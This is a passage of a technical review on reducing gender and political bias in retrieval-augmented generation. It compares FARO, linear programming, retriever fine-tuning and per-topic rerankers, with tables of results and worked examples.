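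Total relevance doesn't depend on rank, so a system can change the predicted bias by reordering a list without losing relevance. It loses relevance only when it replaces a document.

### Linear programming

With five places and 20 candidates, each question has about 1.9 million possible lists, and the lists can't be chosen separately because the limit applies to all the questions together. Zhao and colleagues' baseline method avoids searching through them by letting x take any value from 0 to 1, as if 70% of a document could fill 70% of a place. This turns the task into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. The method then rounds the fractions to whole documents.

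Singh and Joachims used linear programming for fair ranking in 2018, but the fractions in their solution are probabilities. A value of 0.7 means that a document should appear at that rank in 70% of rankings. A standard decomposition turns the table of probabilities into a probability distribution over ordinary rankings, and the system draws one ranking for each request. In their job example, choosing randomly between two rankings was enough to give men and women equal average exposure.

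Rounding should do little harm in Zhao and colleagues' version. Because a single limit connects the questions, there is always a best solution in which at most one question has fractional documents. Rounding that question's list would change the predicted average over 200 questions by about 0.01 at most. A more practical drawback is that a system has to run the program again whenever the questions or the limit change, because each run gives only one solution.

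### FARO

FARO, short for Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization, starts by replacing the limit with a penalty that grows with the square of the predicted lean R_b:

maximise total relevance − λR_b²

The square still ties the questions together. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues use the fact that z² is the largest value that 2θz − θ² can take for any θ (it reaches z² when θ = z). If θ is fixed, the penalty becomes a straight line in R_b. Writing μ for 2λθ and dropping the constant gives

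maximise total relevance − μR_b

R_b is an average over questions plus a constant, so each question now adds its own separate amount to the total. A document in place p has the adjusted score

Rel − (μ/|Q|) × w_p × a

where |Q| is the number of questions and a is +1 for a woman's biography and −1 for a man's. For each question, the program finds the assignment of documents to places with the highest total adjusted score. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard exact method for such problems.

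Zhao and colleagues try 81 values of μ, from −20 to 20 in steps of 0.5, and calculate the predicted lean and total relevance for each. They keep the most relevant result whose predicted lean is within the limit, so nobody has to know the right μ in advance. If the limit changes later, they can pick another of the 81 results without solving the problem again.

The simplest example has one place to fill, a weight of 0.5 and 200 questions. For one question, the best man's biography scores 0.90 and the best woman's 0.84. The adjustment is 0.5μ/200, or 0.0025μ, which FARO adds to the man's score and subtracts from the woman's:

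| μ | Man's adjusted score | Woman's adjusted score | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.840 | man |
| −6 | 0.885 | 0.855 | man |
| −12 | 0.870 | 0.870 | tie |
| −12.5 | 0.869 | 0.871 | woman |
| −20 | 0.850 | 0.890 | woman |

FARO chooses the woman's biography over the man's once μ is below −12, because the replacement loses 0.06 of relevance and raises the predicted average by 0.005, and 0.06/0.005 = 12. At any given negative μ, FARO makes every replacement that loses less than −μ of relevance per unit increase in the predicted average, and no others.

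The search range therefore limits how much relevance the system can give up. With these figures, μ = −20 covers gaps of up to 0.10 between the two scores, or only 0.02 if the weight is 0.1. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, the largest gap covered would be ten times smaller, so the range needs to grow with the question set.

When there are more places, the choice for each question is simpler than the algorithm suggests. A list that favours women and has two women's biographies will always have the two highest-scoring ones, in the places with the largest weights. A list of five therefore comes down to six options, from no women to five. With two places, weights of 0.5 and 0.3, two men at 0.90 and 0.88 and two women at 0.84 and 0.80, there are three:

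| List | Total relevance | Predicted lean without b | Chosen when μ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, man | 1.78 | −0.8 | above −8 |
| Woman, man | 1.74 | +0.2 | between −8 and −33.3 |
| Woman, woman | 1.64 | +0.8 | below −33.3 |

Adding the second woman loses about four times as much relevance per unit of balance gained as adding the first. FARO's search stops at −20, before it would include her.

### Results on four models

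Zhao and colleagues report normalised relevance, which is 1 for the k most relevant of the 20 candidates and 0 for the k least relevant. The share of relevance lost at a score of 0.885 therefore depends on how far apart the best and worst documents are. If the two best had a combined score of 1.80 and the two worst 1.64, 0.885 would correspond to 1.78, a loss of 1% rather than 11.5%. If scores fell in equal steps from first to twentieth, the two chosen documents would have an average rank of about 3.6 instead of 1.5.

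On the political questions, a negative score is a lean towards liberal answers:

| Model | k | Ordinary retrieval | FARO | FARO relevance | Linear program | Linear program relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2 | −0.260 | −0.040 | 0.984 | −0.050 | 0.986 |
| Llama | 3 | −0.240 | −0.060 | 0.995 | −0.090 | 0.996 |
| Llama | 5 | −0.250 | +0.040 | 0.999 | +0.020 | 1.000 |
| Gemma | 2 | −0.145 | −0.155 | 1.000 | −0.155 | 1.000 |
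| Gemma | 3 | −0.175 | −0.140 | 1.000 | −0.190 | 1.000 |
| Gemma | 5 | −0.135 | −0.130 | 1.000 | −0.150 | 1.000 |
| Mistral | 2 | −0.350 | +0.050 | 0.908 | +0.050 | 0.913 |
| Mistral | 3 | −0.360 | +0.040 | 0.910 | +0.060 | 0.918 |
| Mistral | 5 | −0.365 | +0.080 | 0.893 | +0.050 | 0.893 |
| Qwen | 2 | −0.380 | +0.140 | 0.824 | +0.140 | 0.828 |
| Qwen | 3 | −0.470 | +0.050 | 0.809 | infeasible | |
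| Qwen | 5 | −0.420 | −0.040 | 0.877 | infeasible | |

On the gender questions, a negative score is a lean towards men:

| Model | k | Ordinary retrieval | FARO | FARO relevance | Linear program | Linear program relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2 | −0.800 | +0.018 | 0.885 | −0.045 | 0.906 |
| Llama | 3 | −0.755 | −0.082 | 0.932 | −0.164 | 0.934 |
| Llama | 5 | −0.664 | −0.132 | 0.988 | −0.145 | 0.989 |
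| Gemma | 2 | −0.486 | −0.086 | 0.836 | −0.086 | 0.838 |
| Gemma | 3 | −0.468 | −0.095 | 0.848 | −0.127 | 0.856 |
| Gemma | 5 | −0.418 | −0.250 | 0.972 | −0.277 | 0.974 |
| Mistral | 2 | −0.764 | +0.077 | 0.834 | +0.023 | 0.847 |
| Mistral | 3 | −0.623 | −0.041 | 0.852 | −0.023 | 0.855 |
| Mistral | 5 | −0.495 | −0.155 | 0.912 | −0.164 | 0.873 |
| Qwen | 2 | −0.755 | −0.018 | 0.830 | −0.045 | 0.841 |
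| Qwen | 3 | −0.645 | −0.082 | 0.836 | −0.127 | 0.841 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.482 | −0.091 | 0.953 | −0.073 | 0.954 |

The lean shrank most for Llama on gender with two documents. Llama had named the man about 90% of the time, and with FARO's lists it named each gender almost equally often. Each question offers the most relevant man and the most relevant woman as its two answers, so the first woman's biography that FARO adds is normally about the woman in the question. A system answering an open request for notable agronomists would not have this advantage.

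The observed lean was within 0.1 of zero in 17 of the 24 settings with FARO and in 12 with the linear program. The abstract also gives the figure "17 of 24", but for how often the linear formula predicts the output bias of mixes it was not fitted on. The paper doesn't define a successful prediction, so it's unclear whether the figures match by coincidence or the abstract describes the optimisation results loosely.

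FARO's higher count probably comes from its coarse search. The linear program gives up only as much relevance as it has to, so when ordinary retrieval is outside the limit, the program's predicted lean lands exactly on the limit. On gender, its observed scores average −0.105, almost exactly at the limit of −0.1, and half fall outside. FARO searches in steps of 0.5, which often move it slightly further than necessary, and its scores average −0.078. A system that needs to stay within 0.1 in practice should therefore use a tighter limit in the program, such as 0.05.

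Gemma's political answers barely changed because FARO kept the same documents. Its relevance is exactly 1, so at most their order changed. The formula evidently predicted that these documents were already within the limit, although the actual lean was between −0.13 and −0.16. On gender, Gemma met the limit with two documents and with three, but under ordinary retrieval it had refused 43% and 49% of those questions. If it refused as often with FARO's lists, the lean among the questions it answered was about −0.15 and −0.19, and the number of cases that met the limit would fall from 17 to 15.

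For Qwen on politics, the linear program had no solution with three or five documents, yet FARO brought the lean to +0.05 and −0.04. These results are hard to reconcile, because any list of whole documents that satisfies the limit is also a solution to the linear program. FARO may have returned a near-miss, which Zhao and colleagues say it can do when nothing satisfies the limit, but they also write that all the predicted scores satisfied it. If it did return a near-miss, the good results are partly due to prediction errors, because the actual lean was closer to zero than the formula predicted. Mistral's gender result with five documents is also odd, because the linear program should never produce clearly less relevance than FARO under the same limit.

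An earlier version of the paper reported very different political results. Only Gemma was within the limit, and FARO left Mistral at about −0.43 and Qwen at about −0.60, further from balance than ordinary retrieval had. The gender results changed much less between versions. The political results may therefore depend heavily on the fitted weights or on details of the set-up. Zhao and colleagues also seem to have tested FARO on the same questions they used to fit the weights. On a new set of 200 questions, chance alone could move a score by up to 0.14 in either direction, so a model that met the limit on the original questions could easily miss it on new ones.

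Both methods took less than half a second in these tests, and the linear program was usually faster. FARO was faster once each question had more than about 40 candidates. With 100 candidates, it was slightly faster even for 25 questions, and the difference grew as Zhao and colleagues added more questions. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (2020) also warns about using a linear program for every request, because the number of variables grows with the square of the number of items. For most RAG systems, however, either method would take far less time than collecting the thousands of replies needed to fit the weights.

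### What determines the price of balance

The relevance lost with each replacement depends on the gap in relevance between the groups. Singh and Joachims illustrate this with two versions of their job example. In the first, the women's scores are just below the men's, and equal average exposure lowers DCG, a relevance total that gives more weight to higher ranks, from 3.819 to 3.803, or 0.4%. In the second, they reduce the women's relevance to between 0.01 and 0.03 and leave the men's unchanged. The linear program returns the same ranking as before, because its fairness condition doesn't take relevance into account, but DCG is about 21% lower than it would be without the condition.

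The supply of documents about the scarcer group affects how quickly that gap widens. The political collection is evenly split. The gender collection, which Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues describe in *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, has 55,043 biographies of men and 18,774 of women, and the shortage varies by occupation. There are slightly more actresses than actors, but only 12 women among 379 engineers. If the 20 candidates for a question about engineers were a random draw from those 379, about half of the pools would have no biographies of women, and no value of μ could put one in the list.

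With two documents, relevance on gender fell to between 0.83 and 0.89 for all four models. With five, it stayed above 0.91, partly because women's biographies were already in the lower places and FARO could move them up without losing relevance. But three of the four models failed to meet the limit with five documents, so some of the smaller loss in relevance reflects too little correction. A larger pool would help because it only adds options. Singh and Joachims similarly suggest that when no fair ranking exists, adding documents can make the fairness condition possible to meet.

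The model's own lean determines how many replacements the system needs. This is clearest on politics, where the supply of documents is even. Llama came within the limit with a relevance of at least 0.984, but Qwen leans strongly towards liberal answers whatever documents it is given, and its relevance fell to between 0.81 and 0.88. The weights also matter, because a model that follows its documents closely needs fewer replacements to produce the same change.

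The relevance lost grows faster than the lean being corrected. Suppose 200 questions have one place each, the weight is 0.5, and ordinary retrieval picks a man's biography for 180 of them. With an intercept of −0.1, the predicted lean is −0.5, and the system must replace 80 of those biographies with women's to reach −0.1. With an intercept of −0.5, it must replace 160. If the relevance gaps between the best man's and best woman's biographies are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, the first 80 replacements reduce total relevance by 3.6, and all 160 reduce it by 14.2. Doubling the correction loses four times as much relevance because the system starts with the replacements that lose the least.

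At some point, correcting the answer makes more sense than replacing more documents. Haque and colleagues combine the two, but their correction would not remove bias that comes from the model itself.

### Balanced on average, lopsided on each question

The limit applies to the whole question set, so answers to individual questions can still be completely one-sided. A system that always named a woman for 28 of the 55 occupations and a man for the other 27 would have an output bias score of +0.02, well within the limit.

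FARO could push a system towards this kind of result, because it adds women's biographies where doing so reduces relevance least. In this collection, those are likely to be occupations with many women's biographies, such as models, dancers and singers. Engineers and geologists would be among the last to change. The average could then reach zero while the answers matched a stereotype more closely than before. Zhao and colleagues give no results by occupation, so we don't know whether this happened. They acknowledge that meeting the limit does not establish that individual answers are fair.

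One remedy is to set a separate limit for each occupation or topic. FARO could still solve each question on its own, with a different μ for each topic. Relevance would fall further, because women singers could no longer make up for missing women engineers. Some topics would have no solution, and with only four questions per occupation, the measured lean for each would be mostly noise.

A stricter approach would require balance in every list. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) studies this problem for lotteries over rankings, where older methods satisfy their fairness conditions only on average. It finds that some of these lotteries cannot be rebuilt from rankings that each satisfy the group condition. A system that must balance every list therefore has to include that requirement from the start. Even then, a balanced list would not guarantee a balanced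 answer from a model with a strong bias of its own.

### Relevance scores and the quality of evidence

The loss of relevance that FARO reports depends entirely on the relevance score, which here comes from GTE-base, a retriever that compares meanings. The score is a weak indicator of whether a document is accurate, detailed or useful to the generator. If a question asks for the name of an engineer, a biography that opens by calling someone an engineer could score about the same as a longer one that describes what she built, though the longer one would support a much better answer to most follow-up questions.

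The scores may also favour men. GTE-base ranked a man's biography first for 198 of the 220 questions. Men make up 75% of the biographies in the collection but an average of 78% within each occupation, and the questions cover each occupation equally. A retriever that ignored gender would therefore have ranked a man's biography first about 171 times. If the extra 27 reflect the wording of the texts rather than better evidence, replacing some of those biographies loses less than the relevance figures suggest.

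FARO needs only one number for each document, so a better measure could replace similarity and FARO would work just as well. One candidate is the usefulness measure that Kim and Diaz applied in their tests of random ordering. It compares the model's answer with and without the document. This measure would not work with the present test questions, because both names are correct answers to every question and so no document can make the answer more accurate. Measuring how much balancing reduces answer quality would require questions with longer answers that can be partly right, such as a request to describe an agronomist's main contributions.

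## Training the retriever or reranker to correct the lean

Quotas and FARO need a group label for every candidate document, and they treat all documents from one group alike, regardless of how each affects the answer. Developers can instead train the retriever or reranker beforehand, using a few thousand documents they have labeled or the generator's replies, until its scores include the correction. The live system then ranks by score as usual.

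Zhao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a retriever takes more resources and is less exact than choosing the documents directly. Training makes most sense when the live collection has no labels, the same kinds of question keep coming up, and the operator can modify the retriever or reranker.

### Biasing the retriever the other way

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer, Raghunathan and Sap fine-tuned GTE-base, a retriever with 109 million parameters, to favour documents about women. They used 172 training questions that either a woman's or a man's name could answer. For each one they collected up to 27 documents, searching with the question alone, with a request for a female name and with a request for a male name. GPT-4o mini labelled the results, which comes to at most 4,644 documents. For each question q, training minimises

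−ln [Σ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) ÷ (Σ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(q, d⁻)/τ))]

Here cos measures how close a question and a document are, d⁺ is a document about a woman, d⁻ is one about a man, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as questions move closer to documents about women and away from documents about men.

This formula doesn't reward finding relevant documents in general, so too much training could ruin the retriever. Kim and colleagues limited the damage by training only the last one to four layers in some runs, and in others by training the whole retriever and then averaging its parameters with the original ones. They made 60 retrievers for gender and 60 for politics, each in under two GPU hours, and connected 20 of each to six language models.

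The answers' lean followed the retriever's lean (the women's share of top-ranked documents minus the men's) in a roughly straight line, as in the one-document formula from *ReFaRAG*. Here each retriever chose different documents, so the line is a finding rather than a product of the design. Kim and colleagues split the line's intercept into the model's lean without documents and any other effects of receiving a document.

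The table shows what lean the retriever would need for the answers to balance. GTE-base's own lean was −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics, where negative values mean a lean towards men and towards liberal views, respectively.

| Model | Gender, no documents | Gender, ordinary retrieval | Gender, retriever lean needed | Politics, no documents | Politics, ordinary retrieval | Politics, retriever lean needed |
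|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | +0.38 | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | +0.34 | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | +0.32 | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | +0.35 | −0.14 | −0.25 | +0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | +0.38 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | +0.38 | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 |

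The retriever has to lean towards women for the answers to be neutral on gender, because the models lean towards men by themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, moving the retriever's lean from −0.25 (towards men) to +0.38 (towards women) moves the answers' lean from −0.62 to 0, a slope of about 0.98. On that line, a retriever at zero would leave the answers at −0.37. The same calculation gives between −0.30 and −0.40 for the other five models. If every top document were about either a woman or a man, a retriever at +0.38 would rank a document about a woman first for 69% of questions.

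The retriever's effect varies much more between models on politics. By the same rough calculation, shifting the retriever's lean by 0.1 would shift the lean of Llama 3.1 405B's answers by 0.10, but that of Gemma 2 27B's by only 0.01. The documents affected Qwen 2 7B's answers so little, and the model's own lean was so strong, that no retriever could balance them.

Training mostly preserved search quality. On part of BEIR, a set of standard search tests, nDCG for the top result was 0.526 for the original retriever, 0.519 to 0.528 for the gender-balancing ones and 0.481 to 0.526 for the political ones. Two methods that involved no training did worse. Shifting each question's embedding towards the word "female" balanced the answers but cut nDCG to between 0.380 and 0.419. Sampling at random from the top three or eight documents barely changed the lean, because most of those documents were also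 about men.

Kim and colleagues chose the required lean using the test questions themselves, so the balanced result partly reflects that choice. On a new set of 145 gender questions, the same system's result could differ from zero by up to about 0.16 by chance alone. They acknowledge that an operator would need separate validation questions, and that the right lean depends on the language model and perhaps the prompt. They also tested only one retrieved document at a time.

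### Using the generator as the judge

A document's gender label doesn't show how the generator will use the document, so *The Other Side of the Coin* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes its training signal from the generator. Its test gives a model 1,000 stereotyped sentences and records how often the model agrees with them, which measures stereotyping rather than balance between women and men.

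The first method, FairFT, fine-tunes the retriever. For each training query, it retrieves 20 documents and converts their similarity scores into probabilities. It then gives the generator one document at a time, records how likely the generator is to produce the fair reply, and converts those values into a second set of probabilities. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets, which is zero when they match. The retriever learns to score documents higher when they make the fair reply more likely, without needing document labels.

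The second method, FairFilter, involves no training. It uses the generator to check whether each retrieved document could introduce bias, and rejects those that could. A second prompt restores any rejected document that is critical to answering the question.

With web pages retrieved by Contriever, the models agreed with these shares of the stereotypes:

| Generator | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | FairFT | FairFilter |
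|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 57.1% | 24.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 39.6% | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.6% | 23.3% | 25.6% |

FairFT clearly helped only the smallest model. For Llama 3 8B, the improvement was only three sentences in a thousand. FairFilter worked very well for both Llama models but made Mistral and GPT-4o mini worse. It also failed for Llama 3.2 1B when BM25 searched Wikipedia. Agreement rose from 16.7% to 22.6%, and accuracy on a separate set of factual questions fell from 13.5% to 11.2%, the same accuracy as with no documents.

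Some of FairFilter's success comes from removing all the retrieved documents. In the published case study, it removes every document retrieved for a sentence that links a Black woman to soul food, and the model then rejects the stereotype. This is reasonable when the documents add nothing useful. On factual questions, Llama 3 8B still answered 21.0% correctly with the filter, compared with 21.4% without it and 16.1% with no documents. In the same case study, FairFT's retriever found a document on racial bias in crime news, which is more a hint about the desired reply than evidence about the sentence.

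Retrieval doesn't always cause the harm these methods are meant to correct. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered agreement from 5.9% to 4.7% for Llama 3 70B. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found less bias with retrieval across more than 13 bias types. An operator should therefore measure retrieval's effect before training the retriever or reranker.

FairFT also has no obvious use when the right answer is "Both". A document about either Hana Meisel or Theodor Bergmann may make "Both" less likely, so the probability of "Both" doesn't show which of the two the system tends to leave out. Park and colleagues make this objection, and their method starts from the direction of the lean.

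### A separate reranker for each topic

Park and colleagues adapt the reranker, which leaves the retriever's pool unchanged. A reranker also reads the question and document together, so it can take into account which candidate a document supports. The method has five steps:

1. Measure the lean on each topic with validation questions. If answers about actors favour men, the correction for that topic goes towards women.
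2. For each training question, retrieve 30 documents. Give the generator the question with one document at a time, and sample five replies for each.
3. Discard documents that never lead the generator to name either candidate alone. Among the rest, form pairs in which the preferred document more often leads it to name the candidate from the disfavoured group. Keep up to four pairs per question, favouring large differences.
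4. Train a small add-on to the reranker for each topic, with 2.62 million parameters (0.46% of the model).
5. Choose the training settings that leave the smallest lean on the validation questions, provided accuracy falls by no more than half a point.

Suppose the correction is meant to favour women, and a question offers a choice between Meisel, a woman, and Bergmann, a man. Given her biography, the generator names her in four replies out of five. Given his, it names him every time, and given an article on farm schools, it always answers "Neither". The method drops the article and prefers her biography to his. It judges documents by the generator's answers, so they don't need gender labels, and a passage from a man's biography counts in Meisel's favour if it leads the generator to name her.

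Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. If s_c is the preferred document's score and s_r the other's, the loss for a pair is

−ln σ[(s_c − s_r)/1.5] + (λ/2) × [(change in s_c)² + (change in s_r)²]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The first term widens the gap in favour of the preferred document. The second, the anchor, holds both scores near their original values, and λ sets its strength.

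For example, suppose the preferred document starts with a score of 1.0 and the other with 2.2. The model gives the preferred one a 31% chance of winning. If training could set these two scores freely, they would end at about 1.9 and 1.3 with λ = 0.3, reversing their order. With λ = 0.03, they would end near 3.2 and 0. Without an anchor, the gap would keep growing for as long as training continued.

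### Results by topic

Mean absolute disparity fell by 51% on RoMQA and by 40% on TREC. Positive figures are leans towards men:

| Topic | RoMQA, before | RoMQA, after | TREC, before | TREC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and filmmakers | +0.0211 | +0.0165 | +0.0385 | +0.0074 |
| Computer science | −0.0072 | +0.0043 | +0.0002 | −0.0005 |
| Former countries | −0.0121 | +0.0041 | +0.0083 | −0.0076 |
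| Human rights | −0.0356 | +0.0104 | −0.0073 | −0.0075 |
| Literature | +0.0024 | +0.0010 | −0.0031 | −0.0029 |
| Medicine | +0.0046 | +0.0058 | +0.0343 | +0.0226 |
| Netherlands | +0.0194 | −0.0051 | −0.0049 | +0.0018 |
| Sociology | −0.0092 | −0.0019 | +0.0396 | +0.0326 |
| Southeast Asia | −0.0409 | −0.0255 | +0.0043 | +0.0023 |
| Mean absolute disparity | 0.0169 | 0.0083 | 0.0156 | 0.0094 |

Eight of the nine topics moved in the intended direction on each dataset, though several overshot zero. Medicine got slightly worse on RoMQA. Its questions often depend on details that biographies leave out, such as whether someone died of a stroke, so the generator seldom named a candidate, and the topic produced fewer than half as many training pairs per question as any other.

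About half of the RoMQA reduction comes from human rights and Southeast Asia, the two topics with the fewest questions, but the other seven topics still improve by 49%. More than half of the TREC reduction comes from a single topic, actors and filmmakers, and without it the improvement is 24%.

Park and colleagues also tested alternatives and versions of their method with parts removed. The gender-balanced top five, which raised disparity on RoMQA and lowered it on TREC, is left out here:

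| System | Disparity, RoMQA | Accuracy, RoMQA | Disparity, TREC | Accuracy, TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reranker | 0.0169 | 55.1% | 0.0156 | 89.9% |
| Reranker trained for accuracy | 0.0170 | 56.1% | 0.0156 | 89.9% |
| Generator adjusted to discourage gender bias | 0.0174 | 54.9% | 0.0166 | 89.4% |
| One fine-tuned retriever | 0.0162 | 54.3% | 0.0143 | 89.9% |
| Fine-tuned retriever per topic | 0.0118 | 54.8% | 0.0104 | 90.2% |
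| One reranker for all topics | 0.0175 | 55.5% | 0.0135 | 90.1% |
| Reranker per topic, same direction for all | 0.0176 | 54.8% | 0.0102 | 90.3% |
| Reranker per topic, no anchor | 0.0142 | 55.0% | 0.0112 | 90.8% |
| Reranker per topic, full method | 0.0083 | 55.2% | 0.0094 | 90.2% |

The accuracy-trained reranker uses a method from *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which rewards the reranker when the generator answers correctly. This reranker made RoMQA answers slightly more accurate but did not change the lean.

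A single reranker failed even though each topic's training pairs pushed in the right direction. On RoMQA it moved most topics towards men, including three of the four that already favoured men. Forcing every topic in one direction did similar damage, more than doubling the leans for actors and filmmakers and for the Netherlands. It did little harm on TREC, where the leans of the three topics favouring women were close to zero at the start. The anchor helps by allowing larger training steps. Without it, large steps tended to reduce accuracy too much or increase the lean, so only small ones passed the validation test.

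There is therefore fairly strong evidence that each topic needs its own direction, but weaker evidence that generator replies are a better signal than gender labels. Park and colleagues followed the approach of Kim and colleagues to fine-tune a retriever for each topic using only document labels. Its disparity on RoMQA is 0.0118, compared with 0.0083 for the full method, but nearly 90% of that difference comes from human rights, a topic with 15 questions. Across the other eight topics, the average disparities are 0.0085 and 0.0080, respectively.

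Another reason to use the replies, at least for finding the direction of the lean, is that retrieval and answers can favour different groups. On eight of the nine RoMQA topics, the woman's article reached the top five more often than the man's, yet the system favoured men on four of those eight. The retrieval gaps there were small, at most 2.8 points. The mismatch is clearer for former countries on TREC, where the woman's article reached the top five 92.3% of the time and the man's 81.1%, but the answers still leaned slightly towards men. A correction based on retrieval alone would have moved men's articles up and probably increased the lean.

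### How large the improvement is

A fall from 0.0169 to 0.0083 means that, on a typical topic, the surplus of replies naming only the favoured gender drops from about 17 in 1,000 to about 8. On RoMQA, though, the system named only one of the two people about as often after training (18.6% of replies) as before (18.5%). On TREC, that share fell from 6.4% to 5.7%. The method mostly changes which person the system omits, and a student who asks one question would be unlikely to notice the change.

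The RoMQA test also uses the same 961 questions as the training, with different people as candidates, so it shows that the correction carries over to new people but doesn't test it on new questions. TREC has new questions, one for each topic, but Park and colleagues remeasured the direction of each lean on TREC and chose the training settings there too. They had to remeasure the direction because most topics lean different ways on the two datasets, so a correction in the RoMQA direction could have made the TREC answers worse.

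The 51% reduction also looks like a favourable case, since disparity on RoMQA fell by only about a third in three other setups. It fell from 0.0160 to 0.0108 with a different reranker, from 0.0092 to 0.0063 with Qwen 2.5 7B as the generator, and from 0.0302 to 0.0202 with Llama 3 70B as the generator.

### Requirements in a live system

The system has to identify each question's topic before it can choose a reranker. Park and colleagues had a language model assign each question to its main topic. A question about film directors in Southeast Asia belongs to two topics whose corrections on RoMQA go in opposite directions, so a small change in wording could reverse the correction. Other topics may have no dependable direction for a correction, like the seven the study excluded for that reason.

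Each topic also needs many validation questions and some computing time. One training run with its validation takes about 0.44 GPU hours, so trying all 16 combinations of settings on nine topics would take about 63 GPU hours. The probing would probably take more computing, since 148,586 training questions, with 30 documents per question and five replies per document, would require about 22 million short replies.

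A retriever or reranker has to be retrained when the generator changes. Under Llama 3 8B, four RoMQA topics lean towards men, so their rerankers push towards women. Llama 3 70B already favours women on all four, so the old rerankers would probably increase that lean. In *Preference Is Not Intervention*, Zhou (2026) gave nine models the same questions and documents and removed one document at a time. When a removal affected both models in a pair, the document had helped one and hurt the other in 33% of cases. FairFT's effect also varied by generator. Its retriever, trained on the replies of Llama 3.2 1B, lowered agreement with stereotypes for Llama 3 8B, but on Wikipedia it raised Mistral's from 35.6% to 38.1%.

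Testing each document alone also misses how documents work together, so two passages with the same facts about Meisel could both rank high. According to *Beyond Relevance* (2026), most methods for estimating a document's usefulness also treat documents as independent. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem but cite earlier work on the Atlas system, in which training on single documents did about as well as training on the effect of removing each one. That work compared answer quality, and the result may not hold for a lean of one or two points.

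The reinforcement learning method of Wu, Shen and colleagues gets around this by rewarding each choice according to the generator's reply to all the documents selected so far. Adapting it to balance would need a different reward, because balance can only be measured across many replies. One option is to reward "Both" most and give a smaller reward for naming only the candidate the topic disfavours, though this could teach the reranker to leave out the other candidate.

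## Checking whether balance reaches the answer

With quotas, FARO or a retrained reranker, two in every five biographies given to the student's system can be about women, but the answer may still name only men. An operator therefore has to compare the share of women in the retrieved list with the share in the answer, and check whether rebalancing made any answers worse.

### Where the women's share drops

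There are three shares to compare: women's share of the retrieved documents, of the documents the answer uses, and of the people it names. These invented figures are for 200 requests for notable agronomists:

| Women's share of | Before rebalancing | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | 20% | 40% |
| Documents the answer uses | 19% | 30% |
| People the answer names | 18% | 21% |

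Rebalancing raised women's share of the documents by 20 points but their share of the names in the answers by only 3. Some of the gain disappeared because the model made little use of the added biographies. The rest disappeared because the model took background facts from women's biographies without naming the women, or added men from memory.

Group labels show each group's share of the retrieved documents, and looking up the names in the answer shows each group's share of the people mentioned. It is harder to tell which documents the answer used. Kim and Diaz test whether a document implies the answer, but a document can pass even if the generator could have written the same thing from memory. Removing one biography at a time and asking again tests influence better, though it takes five extra replies per question.

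### The gap between retrieval and generation

*Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems* (Avula, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study presented at the SIGIR conference, compared the retrieved lists with the documents the answers used. It turned 46 of the TREC topics into 368 open-ended questions, using two templates for each of four kinds of task: understanding, analysing, evaluating and creating. The questions include what factors have shaped a topic and what future developments we might see in it. The system gave Llama and Mistral models 8, 16 or 32 passages of about 1,000 characters each. The passages came either straight from BM25 or from its top 500 results after BGE, which compares meanings, had reranked them.

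A passage gets less exposure the lower it ranks in the list. Its exposure in the answer is the sum of the scores of the sentences it implies. A program scores each sentence by its average similarity to the rest of the answer. Suppose an answer has three sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A passage about a man implies the first two, and a passage about a woman implies the third. The woman has half the passages but only 0.4/2.1, or 19%, of the exposure in the answer.

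Avula and colleagues scaled both kinds of exposure to the same total and calculated

unfairness = Σ over groups of (exposure − target)²

For gender, the target was the TREC average. For regions, shares of the world population took the place of equal shares. Answers were less fair than the lists behind them at all three context sizes, and the gap was widest with eight passages. A regression estimated what affected the unfairness of the answers:

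| Effect on the answer's unfairness | 8 passages | 16 passages | 32 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra unit of unfairness in the list | +0.969 | +0.800 | +0.770 |
| BM25 instead of BGE, with equally fair lists | +0.011 | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
| Llama 3.2 3B instead of Llama 3.1 8B | +0.011 | +0.007 | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 1B instead of Llama 3.1 8B | about +0.003 | +0.006 | +0.004 |

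With eight passages and a list score of 0.020, the answer would score about 0.019 with BGE and 0.030 with BM25. If these scores came from two groups' shares of exposure, each group's share would miss its target by 10 percentage points at a score of 0.020 and by about 12 at 0.030.

The kind of task mattered only with 32 passages. In that setting, creating and understanding tasks scored 0.004 lower (fairer) than evaluating tasks, but BM25 raised the score for creating tasks by 0.005 and cancelled their advantage. The p-values for these effects were between 0.025 and 0.039, which is weak evidence when a study tests this many combinations.

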